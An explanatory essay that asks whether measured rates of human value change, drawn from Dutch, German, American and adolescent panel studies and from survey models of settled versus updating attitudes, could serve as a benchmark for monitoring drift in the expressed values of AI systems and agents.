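# Human Rates of Value Change as a Standard for Change in AI Values

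## The idea of judging change in AI values by human change

In psychology, a value is a general aim or standard that guides a person's choices across many situations, such as security or care for other people. Values last longer than moods and opinions, but they can change. A person may rank their values differently at fifty than at twenty-five, and a country's average values can shift as younger generations replace older ones. Researchers have measured the first kind of change by questioning the same adults again years later, and the second by repeating surveys of entire populations.

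AI systems also show values in what they answer and do. Across thousands of conversations, for example, a chatbot may favour users' safety over their freedom to take risks. The term "expressed values" refers to such patterns without assuming anything about what produces them. Expressed values can change when a developer retrains the system and while people are using it. One simple proposal for monitoring this change is to measure how fast and in which directions human values change, and to treat faster or stranger change in an AI system as a warning.

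Much of the worry concerns change that nobody chose. LessWrong's *Value Drift*, a reference page on an internet forum that often discusses AI risk, applies the term "value drift" to both people and AI systems, and notes that the change is often not what anyone originally intended. In the strict sense, value drift is gradual change that nobody decided on, while "value change" also includes a considered change of mind or a developer's deliberate correction.

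The idea that human values change at a normal pace came up on the same forum in 2019, in the comments on Gordon Seidoh Worley's post *Let Values Drift*. Worley saw little reason to resist drift. One commenter replied that people have a normal speed and direction of value change, and that a person can depart from them by changing too quickly, too slowly or toward something strange. It seemed normal to the commenter to spend years absorbed in one philosophical system and then move to another, but less healthy to adopt a new ideology every day or keep the same one from age twelve to eighty.

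The comment differs somewhat from the proposal to judge change in AI values by human change. The commenter considered both too little and too much change to be faults, so a standard based on the comment would set a minimum as well as a maximum rate. The commenter also did not want AI goals to change at the human pace, and preferred goals that evolve over millions of years to goals that change within seconds or never. The commenter acknowledged that any choice of a normal speed and direction is a normative assumption, a judgement about how things ought to go. Another participant objected that an AI's values, if left to drift, would almost surely become worthless to people.

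### A comparison, an alarm or a permission

In an invented example, an AI assistant's answers come to give more weight to security, shifting as much in one month as an average adult's do in ten years. People who think this comparison is worth reporting could mean quite different things by it.

People who compare change in AI values to human change might only mean that the human rate is a useful comparison. "Ten years of human change in a month" gives a reader some sense of the size of a change without showing whether it is bad. But the comparison depends on which human change one picks. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) describes societies' values as changing over years, decades or even centuries, and separates this from changes of context, which alter how a system should interpret the values it already has. An AI system's values may seem to change quickly compared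 with a country's, but less quickly compared with a young adult's.

The human rate could also serve as an alarm level, so that somebody investigates when an AI system's values change faster than a person's would. The alarm needs to go off when something is wrong and seldom otherwise, but its level need not mark the border between good and bad change. Whether a human rate would work this way depends on how AI systems go wrong. Developers can also set an alarm level without any human data. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) does something close to this for one firm's AI agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision. The study used fourteen batches of evaluations to estimate how fast the agent drifted. If P is the uncertainty left after the last evaluation, q the drift rate and h the time elapsed, the variance of a forecast of the agent's present state is P +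 qh, so the typical error grows roughly with the square root of time. After about five weeks without an evaluation or update, the firm could no longer tell whether the agent had changed as much as it did in its biggest update.

That estimate is imprecise (the 95% interval runs from 1 to 21 weeks), and the calculation is not specific to values. But it is based on the agent's own record and a size of change that the firm cares about. Anyone who prefers a human rate should give some reason to think it would detect problems better.

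The strongest version of the idea is that human rates show what change is acceptable, so a system whose values change at human speed or slower has done nothing wrong. Nora Ammann argues in *Premise one* that realistic models of human values treat them as malleable, not fixed. The second premise in the same series of posts is that some cases of value change are legitimate and others illegitimate. A reader remarked that polling people at various ages would settle whether they change their values. The reader has a point about malleability, and long-running studies of the same adults are polls of that kind, but polling can't establish whether a change is legitimate. A man who grows cruel over twenty years may be changing at an ordinary speed, while a woman who drops a prejudice after one honest conversation changes much faster than most people do.

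The alarm claim can still hold despite that objection, because an alarm is only a reason to look more closely. But the two claims are easy to confuse. An engineer who reads that a system's values moved "within the human range" may well conclude that the change is acceptable.

### The Schwartz values

All three claims require an agreed list of values to measure. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, describe the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's framework as the most widely used today. Schwartz arranges ten basic values in a circle, in this order: self-direction (thinking and choosing for oneself), stimulation (novelty and excitement), hedonism (pleasure), achievement, power, security, conformity together with tradition, benevolence (care for the people close to one), and universalism (concern for all people and for nature).

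In Schwartz's circle of values, neighbouring values tend to go together and opposite ones tend to conflict. For example, a nurse with a permanent post near her parents might be offered a one-year contract overseas. Accepting would serve stimulation and self-direction, which are neighbours. Staying would serve security and perhaps tradition, which are on the opposite side of the circle. She can look for a compromise, but she cannot fully satisfy both sides. Over many such choices, a person who gives more weight to one side tends to give less to the other. Schwartz calls this opposition openness to change versus conservation. The other main opposition is between self-enhancement (power and achievement) and self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). Hedonism sits between openness to change and self-enhancement.

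The circle also helps define "stranger" in the proposal. If people who come to care more about security usually come to care less about stimulation, then an AI system whose answers came to give much more weight to both would depart from the human pattern, even if it changed slowly.

### Three measures of stability

The question "How much did these people's values change?" has several correct answers, because researchers can compare many people on one value or compare many values within one person. The table below shows invented ratings of three values by four people, on a scale from 1 to 6, at two dates ten years apart. The last column and the last row show correlations. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same at both dates, 0 means the two orders are unrelated, and −1 means the order has reversed.

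| | Security | Stimulation | Benevolence | Profile stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 → 3 | 4 → 5 | 6 → 6 | 1.0 |
| Boris | 3 → 4 | 5 → 3 | 4 → 5 | −0.5 |
| Clara | 4 → 5 | 2 → 4 | 5 → 6 | 1.0 |
| David | 5 → 6 | 3 → 2 | 4 → 4 | 1.0 |
| Average | 3.5 → 4.5 | 3.5 → 3.5 | 4.75 → 5.25 | |
| Rank-order stability | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | |

Mean-level change is the change in a group's average score on a value. It is one point for security and zero for stimulation.

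Rank-order stability is the degree to which people keep their positions relative to one another on a value. Everyone's security score rose by the same amount, so Anna still has the lowest score and David the highest, and the correlation between the two dates is 1.0. The average stimulation score did not change, but knowing who scored high at the first date doesn't help predict who scores high at the second.

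Profile stability is how much a person's ranking of values stays the same. Anna ranked benevolence first, stimulation second and security third at both dates, while Boris ranked stimulation first at the first date and last at the second.

All three of Clara's scores went up, which might mean that she cares more about everything, or only that she now chooses higher ratings. A common remedy, which Leijen and colleagues used for their averages, is to subtract each person's average score from each of that person's scores, which leaves the relative importance of each value. Clara's average rose from 3.67 to 5. Her security score was a third of a point above her average at the first date and equal to it at the second, so security became slightly less important to her relative to her other values, even though its score rose.

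The choice of measure matters a lot for AI systems. If an update made every copy of a model value security more by the same amount, rank-order stability among the copies would stay at 1.0, while mean-level change would equal the full shift. An evaluator can calculate profile stability for a single system, without ranking it against others.

### Four ways a running system can change

An AI model's behaviour depends on the text it is processing and on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Either can change after release.

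The familiar way to change a model is to train it further and replace the old version with the new one, for some or all users. Cursor, a company that makes programming software, has described training its coding model Composer on users' interactions with it and producing a new checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, every five hours. Daily Dose of DS, a machine-learning tutorial site, dates that account to March 2026 and treats five hours as the fastest pace. At that pace, a programmer could use more than thirty versions in a week.

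A system could also learn from its work by updating its weights during use, with no separate release, but most released models do not. In October 2026 Google Research's *The sleep framework*, by Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni, described large language models as largely static once deployed, with a fixed knowledge cutoff. It proposed a "sleep phase" in which a model would absorb new facts while limiting catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities as new learning overwrites them. The paper presents this as research, not as a product feature. Cursor's method does not update weights during use, since each checkpoint stays fixed while it is in service, but a user who meets a new checkpoint several times a day might not notice the difference.

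Carrying notes between sessions does not change an AI system's weights. The system writes down what it has learned about a user or a task and reads some of those notes back in the next session. Agents of this kind were an established technology by late 2026. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (November 2026) describes the groundwork for persistent personal agents as well developed and cites Reflexion, a method in which an agent writes feedback to itself to improve later attempts. *Artificial Id* (September 2026) observes that what an agent retains increasingly persists from one session to the next, though people still usually supply its tasks.

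Stored notes can drift even when nobody edits them. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) traces this mainly to repeated summarizing, which loses detail each time. For example, a note that a user mildly prefers short answers might become a note that the user insists on them. The paper measures drift as the distance between numerical representations of the current notes and a trusted reference record.

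Some agents also keep a file that describes their own character, and may have permission to edit it. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, sorts the changeable parts of a persistent agent into five layers: the original training on text, the later training that shapes conduct, the self-description, the memory, and changes to the weights caused by the agent's own activity. Anyone can read a self-description and restore an old one. A reviewer can also read the notes in memory but cannot easily tell how strongly they will affect later decisions, and changes to weights are close to unreadable. Tallam scores each layer on how hard it is to govern. The score rises with the frequency and downstream effects of changes, and falls where people can see and undo them. Self-description gets 0.02, memory 0.61 and weight changes 0.90. The inputs are Tallam's own illustrative guesses, so only the ordering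 deserves much attention. A small test by Tallam provides a little evidence for the gap between self-description and memory. Restoring the original self-description left about two-thirds of a shift toward brisk, decisive answers in place, because the agent had kept its notes.

A long conversation can change a model's behaviour without a weight update or stored notes, because the model responds to everything said so far. This can happen to any released chatbot. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) reports that an agent with a specified character gradually loses it over a long session and falls back on generic behaviour. Values may hold better than voice. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave simulated personas assigned values and found that 1.9% to 6.4% of them drifted on its strict measure, depending on the model. However, it compared the first two conversations with the whole history,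 including those two, so it could miss a late shift.

If a session closes without leaving notes, any shift in values it produced disappears, so of the kinds of change in AI values, this one is the least like a change of values in an adult and the most like a mood. But sessions are no longer always brief. As *Artificial Id* points out, an agent may work toward one objective for hours or days, and a passing shift can affect a lot of work in that time.

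## Studies that follow the same adults for years

Panel studies ask the same people the same questions repeatedly. Few have tracked adults' values for more than three years, and the longest are Dutch and German. In these panels, the average score on a value changes by at most about 0.06 standard deviations a year, where a standard deviation is the typical spread of scores between people. The average changes fastest among people in their twenties.

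### Twelve years in the Netherlands

Leijen and colleagues analysed data from an internet panel drawn at random from the Dutch population register. Their sample was the 1,599 people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, who answered the questions about values in all seven surveys between 2008 and 2020. Participants rated the importance of items such as "an exciting life" and "family security", from an older list by the psychologist Milton Rokeach. The researchers sorted the items into nine of Schwartz's values, leaving out tradition. Stimulation and power were each measured by a single item, so chance affects them more than the others.

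Fewer than a quarter of the 6,700 people who answered in 2008 completed all seven surveys. Those who did were almost four years older on average than the original group, and slightly better educated. People who keep answering surveys for twelve years may also have more stable values than others, in which case the study understates change.

Profile stability is the correlation between a person's ranking of the nine values in 2008 and their ranking in 2020. From the oldest generation to the youngest, it averaged .62 for the Silent generation (born 1925–1945), .64 for Baby-boomers (born 1946–1964), .56 for Generation X, and .48 for Millennials (born 1980–1992). Individuals varied widely. A quarter of the whole sample scored below .47, and at least one person's ranking almost completely reversed. The Millennial average is based on only 106 people, whose average age in 2008 was 21.

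These correlations also somewhat overstate how stable each person's values are. Part of the .48 comes from an order of values that nearly everyone shares. Most Dutch people rank benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, so the rankings of two strangers would usually correlate too.

To measure speed and direction, Leijen and colleagues fitted a growth model, which estimates a starting level and a yearly slope for each person on each value. For stimulation, the average slope was +0.008 points a year in the Silent generation and 0.054 lower among Millennials, so the Millennials' slope was −0.046. This figure applies to women without higher education, the model's reference group. The variance of people's starting levels, adjusted for generation, age, gender and education, was 0.609, and its square root gives a between-person SD of 0.78. Dividing 0.046 by 0.78 shows that stimulation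 fell by about 0.06 SD a year in this group of Millennials, or 0.7 SD over the twelve years.

The same calculation for the six values that changed in at least one generation gives these yearly rates, in between-person SDs:

| Value | Silent generation | Baby-boomers | Generation X | Millennials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | +0.007 | +0.033 | +0.030 | +0.065 |
| Universalism | −0.003 | +0.014 | +0.029 | +0.048 |
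| Self-direction | −0.012 | +0.010 | +0.022 | +0.041 |
| Benevolence | −0.013 | −0.005 | +0.003 | +0.030 |
| Stimulation | +0.010 | −0.018 | −0.032 | −0.059 |
| Power | +0.011 | −0.012 | −0.026 | −0.054 |

Millennials changed about twice as fast as Generation X on most of these values, and most of the oldest generation's changes were too small to distinguish from zero. Hedonism, achievement and conformity did not change detectably in any generation. Within each generation, the model estimates that security rises faster among men and among the highly educated, so a Millennial man with a degree would gain about 0.09 SD a year in security, compared with 0.065 for the reference group.

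A group's average slope can be a poor guide to how fast its members change. For stimulation, individual slopes had a standard deviation of about 0.04 points a year around the group average. In the oldest generation, the average was close to zero because rises and falls mostly cancelled out. If individual slopes follow a bell curve, about a quarter of that generation changed at least as fast, in either direction, as the average Millennial. An AI system is more like one person than a generation, so the spread of individual slopes may be a better comparison for it than the average.

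### Two readings of one panel

Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, analyzed the same panel differently. They included all 10,860 people aged 25 to 70 who had answered enough of the value questions at least once. These people took part in three surveys on average. The analysis stopped at 2019 to exclude the pandemic, and it adjusted for unemployment and economic growth.

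In their analysis, universalism rose by 0.021 SD a year, hedonism rose by 0.008, and stimulation and achievement each fell by 0.015. Benevolence and conformity did not change on average, because they rose among younger participants and fell among older ones. Stimulation and achievement fell among younger participants but had more or less stopped falling among older ones.

These rates look slower than those of Leijen and colleagues partly because the two analyses use different SDs. Smallenbroek and Stanciu divided by the SD of all answers, which includes differences between one person's answers in different years. Differences between people account for only about half of the variance in those answers. Converted to a between-person SD, their fall in stimulation is about 0.021 a year, between the Baby-boomer and Generation X rates in the table above, so the two analyses agree fairly well on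 how fast stimulation changes.

The two teams disagree about why older and younger people differ. Older Dutch people, for example, care less about excitement than younger ones do. Leijen and colleagues attribute most such differences to generation, meaning that people born earlier cared less about excitement to begin with. Smallenbroek and Stanciu attribute most of them to age. The panel can't fully settle the matter, because a person's age is the survey year minus the birth year. Anyone aged 60 in 2010 was born around 1950, so researchers can't separate the effects of age, birth year and survey year without adding an assumption. The two teams added different ones. Leijen and colleagues compared four broad generations and measured age only within each. Smallenbroek and Stanciu used ten narrower birth groups and let the rate of change vary with the age at which people joined the panel. The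 teams agree on hedonism, where both found a real difference between people born earlier and later.

Some of the other disagreements may come from how the teams assigned items to values. Leijen and colleagues counted "freedom" towards self-direction and "wisdom" towards universalism, while Smallenbroek and Stanciu did the reverse. That may help explain why self-direction rose among younger people in one analysis and stayed level in the other. One team measured power by "social recognition" alone, while the other made it a third of its measure of achievement. A rate of value change is therefore specific to a questionnaire and a way of scoring it, even when two papers use the same name for the value.

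### German and American adults

*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) uses two German panels that ran longer than the Dutch one. The smaller consists of peace activists and sympathizers. Researchers in West Berlin recruited them as children and teenagers in 1985 and began asking about their values in 1999. The analysis covers 242 of them, whose average age was 28 in 1999 and 46 in 2017. They rated ten short phrases, such as "social order" and "daringness", on a nine-point scale.

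Among the activists, conservation rose most, by 0.49 points in 18 years. That is 0.38 of the standard deviation (SD) between participants in 1999, or about 0.02 SD a year. Self-transcendence rose and self-enhancement fell at about half that rate. Openness to change dropped from 4.76 to 4.58 in the first ten years but was back at 4.76 by 2017, so comparing only the first and last surveys would show no change.

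The larger panel is a representative survey of German households. From it, Smallenbroek and colleagues selected 7,833 West Germans born between 1966 and 1978, who were 21 on average in 1990 and 45 in 2016. Participants answered on a four-point scale. The figures below are for people without tertiary education, and the last two columns show values relative to the spread between participants in 1990.

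| | Change in points, 1990–2016 | Change in SDs | SDs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation | +0.36 | +0.56 | +0.022 |
| Self-transcendence | +0.15 | +0.31 | +0.012 |
| Self-enhancement | −0.35 | −0.73 | −0.028 |
| Openness to change | −0.43 | −0.73 | −0.028 |

The yearly figures are averages, and the pace was uneven. Most of the change came between people's mid-twenties and mid-thirties, and by their mid-forties conservation had started to fall back.

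Only 22% of the participants in this table gave answers spanning the whole period. Most of the others answered either up to 2008 or from 2010 onwards, so the 26-year curve joins answers from different people. The questionnaire was also not written to measure Schwartz's values. Its conservation items are about a happy partnership and having children, and its openness items are about seeing the world and fulfilling one's potential. A new father of thirty who now rates children above travel may therefore be describing his stage of life more than a general aim.

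The researchers checked the questionnaire by giving it to 1,027 people together with a standard Schwartz questionnaire. Its items fell in the right quarters of Schwartz's circle of values, though the conservation items were closest to a question about modesty. The paper is also inconsistent about some starting levels (self-enhancement among the activists begins at 3.14 in one place and 4.13 in another), so the changes are more trustworthy than the levels.

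An American study with quite different scales found a similar rate of change. Thalmayer, Saucier and colleagues (2019), in *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood*, surveyed 864 adults aged 18 to 63 up to four times, a year apart. One scale measured "unmitigated self-interest", the view that personal interest is the main source of good in life. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average fell by 0.26 points a year, and the SD of people's starting levels was 13.4. At that rate, the average would fall by 0.19 SD in a decade and take about 52 years to fall by one SD. Materialism also fell, while scores for duty to family and enjoyment of close relationships rose.

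Three years is a short time to detect such slow change. The model measured time by participants' age instead of survey year, so the estimate reflects differences between older and younger participants as well as change within each person. Unlike the Dutch growth model, it showed no reliable differences in how fast individuals changed, which might also be due to the short interval.

All these studies rely on self-reports, and someone could keep giving the same flattering self-description while their priorities shifted. To address this, Dobewall and Aavik (2016), in *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values*, also asked people who knew the participants to rate the participants' values. Over three years, these ratings were no less stable than the self-ratings. This is somewhat reassuring, although friends and relatives can also hold on to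 an old impression.

### Faster change before adulthood

Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, questioned 270 people in their twenties three times, four years apart. Rank-order stability (people's positions relative to one another) averaged .69 over the first four years and .77 over the next four. Each person's own ranking of values also became more stable. For three-quarters of the participants, the correlation between their earlier and later rankings was above .45 in the first interval and above .61 in the second.

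Teenagers' values are less stable than those of people in their twenties. Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues (2026), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, gave a questionnaire to 465 high-school students, three-quarters of them boys, four times between the ages of 15 and 18. Over those three years, rank-order stability ranged from .30 for freedom of action to .56 for following rules. Even the highest figure is below the four-year average for people in their twenties, although the interval was shorter.

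Some of the gap may come from measurement error, because the teenagers' questionnaire divided Schwartz's circle into nineteen narrow values instead of ten, and narrow scales usually contain more error. But Bardi, Lee and colleagues (2009) found a similar pattern with the ten broader values in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*. They tested 811 students, aged 15 on average, in Germany and neighbouring countries at the beginning and end of a school year. After only nine months, the correlations between the two tests ranged from .58 to .68, slightly below the average for young adults after four years.

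The adolescent study also shows that profile stability comes partly from a ranking of values that the whole group shares. The students' overall profile stability was .66, but it fell to .45 when the researchers removed the ranking typical of the group, leaving only what was distinctive about each student. Leijen and colleagues made no such correction, so their .48 for Millennials over twelve years probably overstates how stable those people's distinctive rankings were.

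Teenagers also change in a different direction from adults. The students Bardi and colleagues tested came to value power and achievement more, and benevolence and universalism less. In the 2026 study, the desire for power over others also rose and benevolence fell, although concern for nature increased. Growing more interested in power is common at sixteen but unusual at forty, at least on average, so a human standard for the direction of change would have to specify an age.

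Jin (2010), in *Stability and change in values*, combined results from longitudinal studies across the life span. Rank-order stability rose with age and peaked in the later part of emerging adulthood, the years between adolescence and settled adult life. The largest changes in average values also came in emerging adulthood. Both can happen together because a group's average can change while its members keep the same rank order.

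### Which values rise and which fall

Across the adult panels, conservation and self-transcendence mostly rise with age and self-enhancement mostly falls. Openness to change varies more from study to study.

| Panel | Conservation | Self-transcendence | Self-enhancement | Openness to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Millennials, 2008–2020 | Security up, conformity level | Up | Power down, achievement level | Stimulation down, self-direction up |
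| Dutch people aged 25–70, 2008–2019 | Conformity up in the young, down in the old | Universalism up; benevolence up in the young, down in the old | Achievement down in the young | Stimulation down in the young, self-direction level |
| German activists, ages 28–46 | Up | Up | Down | Down, then up again |
| West Germans, ages 21–45 | Up | Up | Down | Down, then level |
| Young adults in their twenties, eight years | Up | Up | Power up, achievement down | Level |

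A common explanation, which Smallenbroek and Stanciu call the maturity principle, is that people adapt to adult roles. As they take on partners, children and jobs, they come to care more about getting along with others and less about excitement and personal success. The principle fits the study's younger participants well but fits the older ones badly, because their benevolence and conformity declined. Smallenbroek and Stanciu point out that researchers usually assume the opposite about later life.

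The largest apparent conflict is over a New Zealand study. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed a national sample of 3,962 people aged 25 to 75 for three years. Value priorities were highly stable, and older participants gave more weight to self-transcendence and conservation than younger ones did. Later papers disagree about how individuals changed over that period. Leijen and colleagues describe self-transcendence and conservation as rising, while Smallenbroek and Stanciu report that individuals' scores fell on all four broad values, including these two.

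The scoring may explain part of this. According to Smallenbroek and Stanciu, the New Zealand study did not subtract each person's average rating from their ratings, so a value's rating could fall while its relative importance rose. The New Zealand data are good evidence of slow change and of differences between age groups, but not of the direction of change.

### Compatible values tend to move together

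Group averages can't show whether one person's values change in a coordinated way. If security rose in half of a group and stimulation fell in the other half, the averages could look the same as if both changes had happened in everyone. Bardi and colleagues therefore subtracted each participant's first score on each value from the second and looked at which changes went together. Schwartz's circle predicts that people whose security scores rise a lot will also tend to rise in conformity and fall in stimulation.

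Besides the 811 school students, they studied 129 British university students over a year, another 119 over three months, and 135 Australian adults over two years. In all four groups, a map of the changes resembled Schwartz's circle. Neighboring values tended to rise or fall together, while values on opposite sides tended to change in opposite directions. The two studies led by Vecchione, one of young adults and one of adolescents, later found the same pattern.

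Bardi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the discomfort of holding conflicting aims. Suppose an employee has come to care more about both conformity and self-direction, and a manager asks for something the employee objects to. Complying would serve conformity and refusing would serve self-direction, so the employee is torn, and will be again the next time this happens. One such conflict may change nothing, but a long series gives the employee a reason to give up one of the two values. If they are right, coordinated change should take time, and the match to the circle was indeed weakest among the students followed for only three months. In that group, stimulation and hedonism, which are neighbours on the circle, tended to move in opposite directions.

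In three of the four groups, the researchers subtracted each person's average from their scores, so a rise in some values had to come with a fall in others. This doesn't fully explain the result, because the subtraction doesn't determine which values fall. A rise in security could have been balanced by a fall in conformity just as easily as by a fall in stimulation, and the data showed a fall in stimulation.

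People's values do change in a coordinated way, but only loosely. The two main oppositions in the circle accounted for only 33% to 36% of the variation in how people's values changed. Benevolence and universalism swapped places in three of the groups, and among the Australians, concern for social justice and peace changed along with security, although the theory separates the two. Many individuals must have changed in ways the circle would not predict, so a single change of that kind in an AI system would be weak evidence that something had gone wrong.

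### What broad categories and single surveys hide

Several of these studies report four broad categories instead of ten values, which makes the results easier to read but hides some of the changes. For example, openness to change includes both self-direction and stimulation. Among the Dutch Millennials, self-direction rose by about 0.04 SD a year while stimulation fell by 0.06, so averaging the two would show only a slow decline in openness.

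Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Values Across the Lifespan*, looked for this problem in a much larger sample. They used answers from 80,814 people aged 18 to 75 who took an online *TIME* magazine quiz between 2017 and 2023 that matched people with *Star Wars* characters by their values. The researchers tested how well a person's values predicted their age. Four broad categories of values explained 4.4% of the variation in age, and the twenty separate questions explained 12.1%.

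The broad categories did worse because their parts were related to age in opposite directions. Within self-enhancement, people who valued power more tended to be older, while people who valued achievement more tended to be younger. The two questions on conformity split in the same way, with respect associated with being older and behaving properly with being younger. So did the two questions on benevolence, where attention to others' needs was associated with being older and helping people was associated with being younger.

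These associations were estimated with the other values held constant, so they can differ from the unadjusted trends. Self-transcendence rose slightly with age in the researchers' unadjusted graphs, but higher self-transcendence was associated with being younger once the model accounted for the other three categories. The graphs also showed that answers to different questions about the same value diverged with age, for example on achievement and conformity. An evaluator who tracks only four broad scores for an AI system could miss changes of this kind.

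The quiz is a cross-sectional study, meaning it questions each person once and compares people of different ages, so it can't measure a rate of change, however large the sample. Dividing the gap between 25-year-olds and 65-year-olds by forty gives a yearly rate only if today's 65-year-olds had the same values at 25 as today's 25-year-olds. Gvirtz and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred change without observing it, and that growing up in a different period could explain some of the differences. A single survey also can't show how many people's scores rose or fell while the average stayed the same.

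Comparing generations in a single survey can give the wrong rate of value change. In the Dutch panel in 2008, Millennials scored 0.60 on hedonism, while the Silent generation, who were 46 years older on average, scored 0.08. Dividing the difference in scores by the difference in ages suggests that hedonism falls by about 0.011 points a year as people grow older. But Leijen and colleagues found no detectable fall in any generation over the next twelve years.

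## Separating lasting change from fluctuation in the answers

People answer the same question differently on different occasions even when their values have not changed. A man may rate "an exciting life" a 6 just after a holiday and a 4 a year later when he is short of sleep. He may also misread the scale or click the wrong box. Researchers comparing two surveys cannot tell this fluctuation from value change. It has little effect on a group's average, because accidentally high and low answers offset each other, but it makes individuals look much more changeable than they are.

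The Dutch panel gives an idea of the size of the problem. Leijen and colleagues calculated the rank-order stability of nine values between each survey and the next, and between the first survey and the last. These are the averages over the nine values:

| Surveys compared | Years apart | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 and 2009 | 1 | .532 |
| 2013 and 2014 | 1 | .549 |
| 2009 and 2011 | 2 | .529 |
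| 2011 and 2013 | 2 | .541 |
| 2014 and 2017 | 3 | .525 |
| 2017 and 2020 | 3 | .525 |
| 2008 and 2020 | 12 | .441 |

Most of the gap between a one-year correlation of .53 and a perfect 1 must come from fluctuation in people's answers rather than lasting change. Such fluctuation lowers the correlation between any two surveys, however close together they are. If people's relative positions really changed enough each year to produce a correlation of .53, the correlation would be about .15 after three years and practically zero after twelve. Instead, it hardly falls between one year and three.

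### Settled dispositions and active updating

In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, the sociologists Kiley and Vaisey (2020) propose a way to tell lasting change from fluctuation by comparing two models of how a person arrives at an answer. They use "personal culture" to mean a person's attitudes, beliefs, values and habits.

In the settled dispositions model, each person has a fixed baseline, U, and the answer at time t is that baseline plus a passing influence: yₜ = U + vₜ. A news story or a bad mood can change this year's answer, but it doesn't affect the next one. In the active updating model, the answer is the previous answer plus a new influence: yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + vₜ. A change this year therefore carries over into next year's answer and lasts until later influences offset it.

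Two surveys can't separate these models, but three can. Suppose a woman rates "an exciting life" 2 in 2010 and 4 in 2012. If her disposition is settled, the two answers are equally good clues to it, and the best guess for 2014 is their average, 3. If she has updated, the 2012 answer has replaced the earlier one, and the best guess is 4. Kiley and Vaisey combine the two predictions in one equation:

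expected y₃ = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

The weight φ (phi) is the share of the prediction that comes from the more recent answer. It is .5 if the two earlier answers count equally, as the settled model predicts, and 1 if only the more recent one counts, as it would if people updated and never fluctuated. Of the other two parameters, α is a constant and β measures how well the first two answers together predict the third. β is close to 0 if people answer at random and close to 1 if they hardly fluctuate. A question can be "settled" and still have a low β, because people who have only a vague leaning and answer almost at random around it also return to the same baseline.

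Kiley and Vaisey applied the equation to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey that interviewed three groups of adults between 2006 and 2014, each three times over about four years. For most questions φ was between .5 and .6. For 75 of them, about 40%, the data gave no reason to prefer another value to .5.

One question asked whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Its φ of .62 was higher than that of three-quarters of the questions. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 switched between the first and second interviews. If all these switches were fluctuation, about half of the switchers, or 129, should have given their new answer again at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the surplus of 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. The true number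 may be about twice that. If everyone who really changed kept the new answer, and half of the other switchers repeated theirs by chance, 37 people changed, which is still only 1.6% of the sample in two years.

Lasting change was more common for things that other people or objects help keep in place, such as churchgoing, party membership and owning a gun. It also appeared in every question about gay rights, a prominent political issue at the time. The highest φ was for confidence in the executive branch of the federal government, and it came from the one panel in which a new president took office between the first and second interviews. Many respondents in that panel may have judged a different president by the same standards.

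Few of the 183 questions are about values in Schwartz's sense. One of the closest, on whether children should obey adults or think for themselves, sets conformity against self-direction, and it showed some updating. Age made less difference than one might expect from the studies of young adults. Only 22 of the 108 questions with any sign of updating showed a consistent age difference. Younger people updated more on most of those 22, but older people updated more on eight.

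The method can miss lasting change in three ways, which matters for estimating a human rate of change. Fluctuation pulls φ towards .5, so a question on which people are slowly changing can look settled. If everyone shifts by the same amount, the shift appears in the constant α and not in φ. If people made lasting changes in new directions between every pair of interviews, those changes would be hard to distinguish from noise.

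### A stricter test of the same questions

In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) fitted models to all three answers at once, whereas their earlier equation had predicted only the third. They also kept the three groups of respondents separate, which gave 536 three-wave data sets. For each data set, they compared the best of two settled models with the best of four updating models, using a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters.

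A settled model fit better in 71% of the data sets and an updating model in 16%. Neither was clearly better in the rest. Of the 176 questions that all three groups answered, 69 favored the settled model in every group. Only three favored the updating model in every group: reading a newspaper, going to a bar, and having a gun at home. The gun question is a useful check on the method because a gun stays in the home until someone gets rid of it, so a change in the answer should tend to last.

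Vaisey and Kiley warn against reading the 16% as the share of people who change or as a speed of change. The parameter that carries one answer over into the next, ρ (rho), detects whether any updating happened during the four years but does not measure its rate. A few people making large changes can be enough for the test to favor an updating model. The test can also give a settled result when lasting change occurred in too few people, or was too small, to be detected. The 71% and the 16% are therefore good evidence of how common detectable change is across survey questions, but nobody can convert them into a yearly rate.

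A German replication found even less updating. In *Methodological Aspects of Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture*, Silber, Struminskaya and colleagues (2021) asked about 400 people the same 47 questions three times and found lasting change on only four questions. The surveys were two to three months apart, which they acknowledge left little time for lasting change. The replication is better evidence that answers fluctuate over a few months than that values stay the same over years.

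There is also a mathematical reason to be cautious about the word "settled". Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2025), in *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity*, prove that a settled dispositions model is statistically identical to a model in which nobody has a fixed disposition. Their simplest illustration is an urn with one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. Chance in the early draws moves some urns towards red and others towards black, and each urn's proportion gradually steadies. The resulting sequences of draws have exactly the same probabilities as sequences from urns whose proportions were set at random in advance, so no statistical test can distinguish the two kinds of urn.

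In the version of the model for attitudes, everyone starts out alike. Each new answer depends on the average of all the person's earlier answers, plus a random element that shrinks over time. People never stop updating, but they come to look settled because a long history weighs more than one new experience. Kiley and Vaisey define active updating using only the latest answer, so their tests don't rule out this model.

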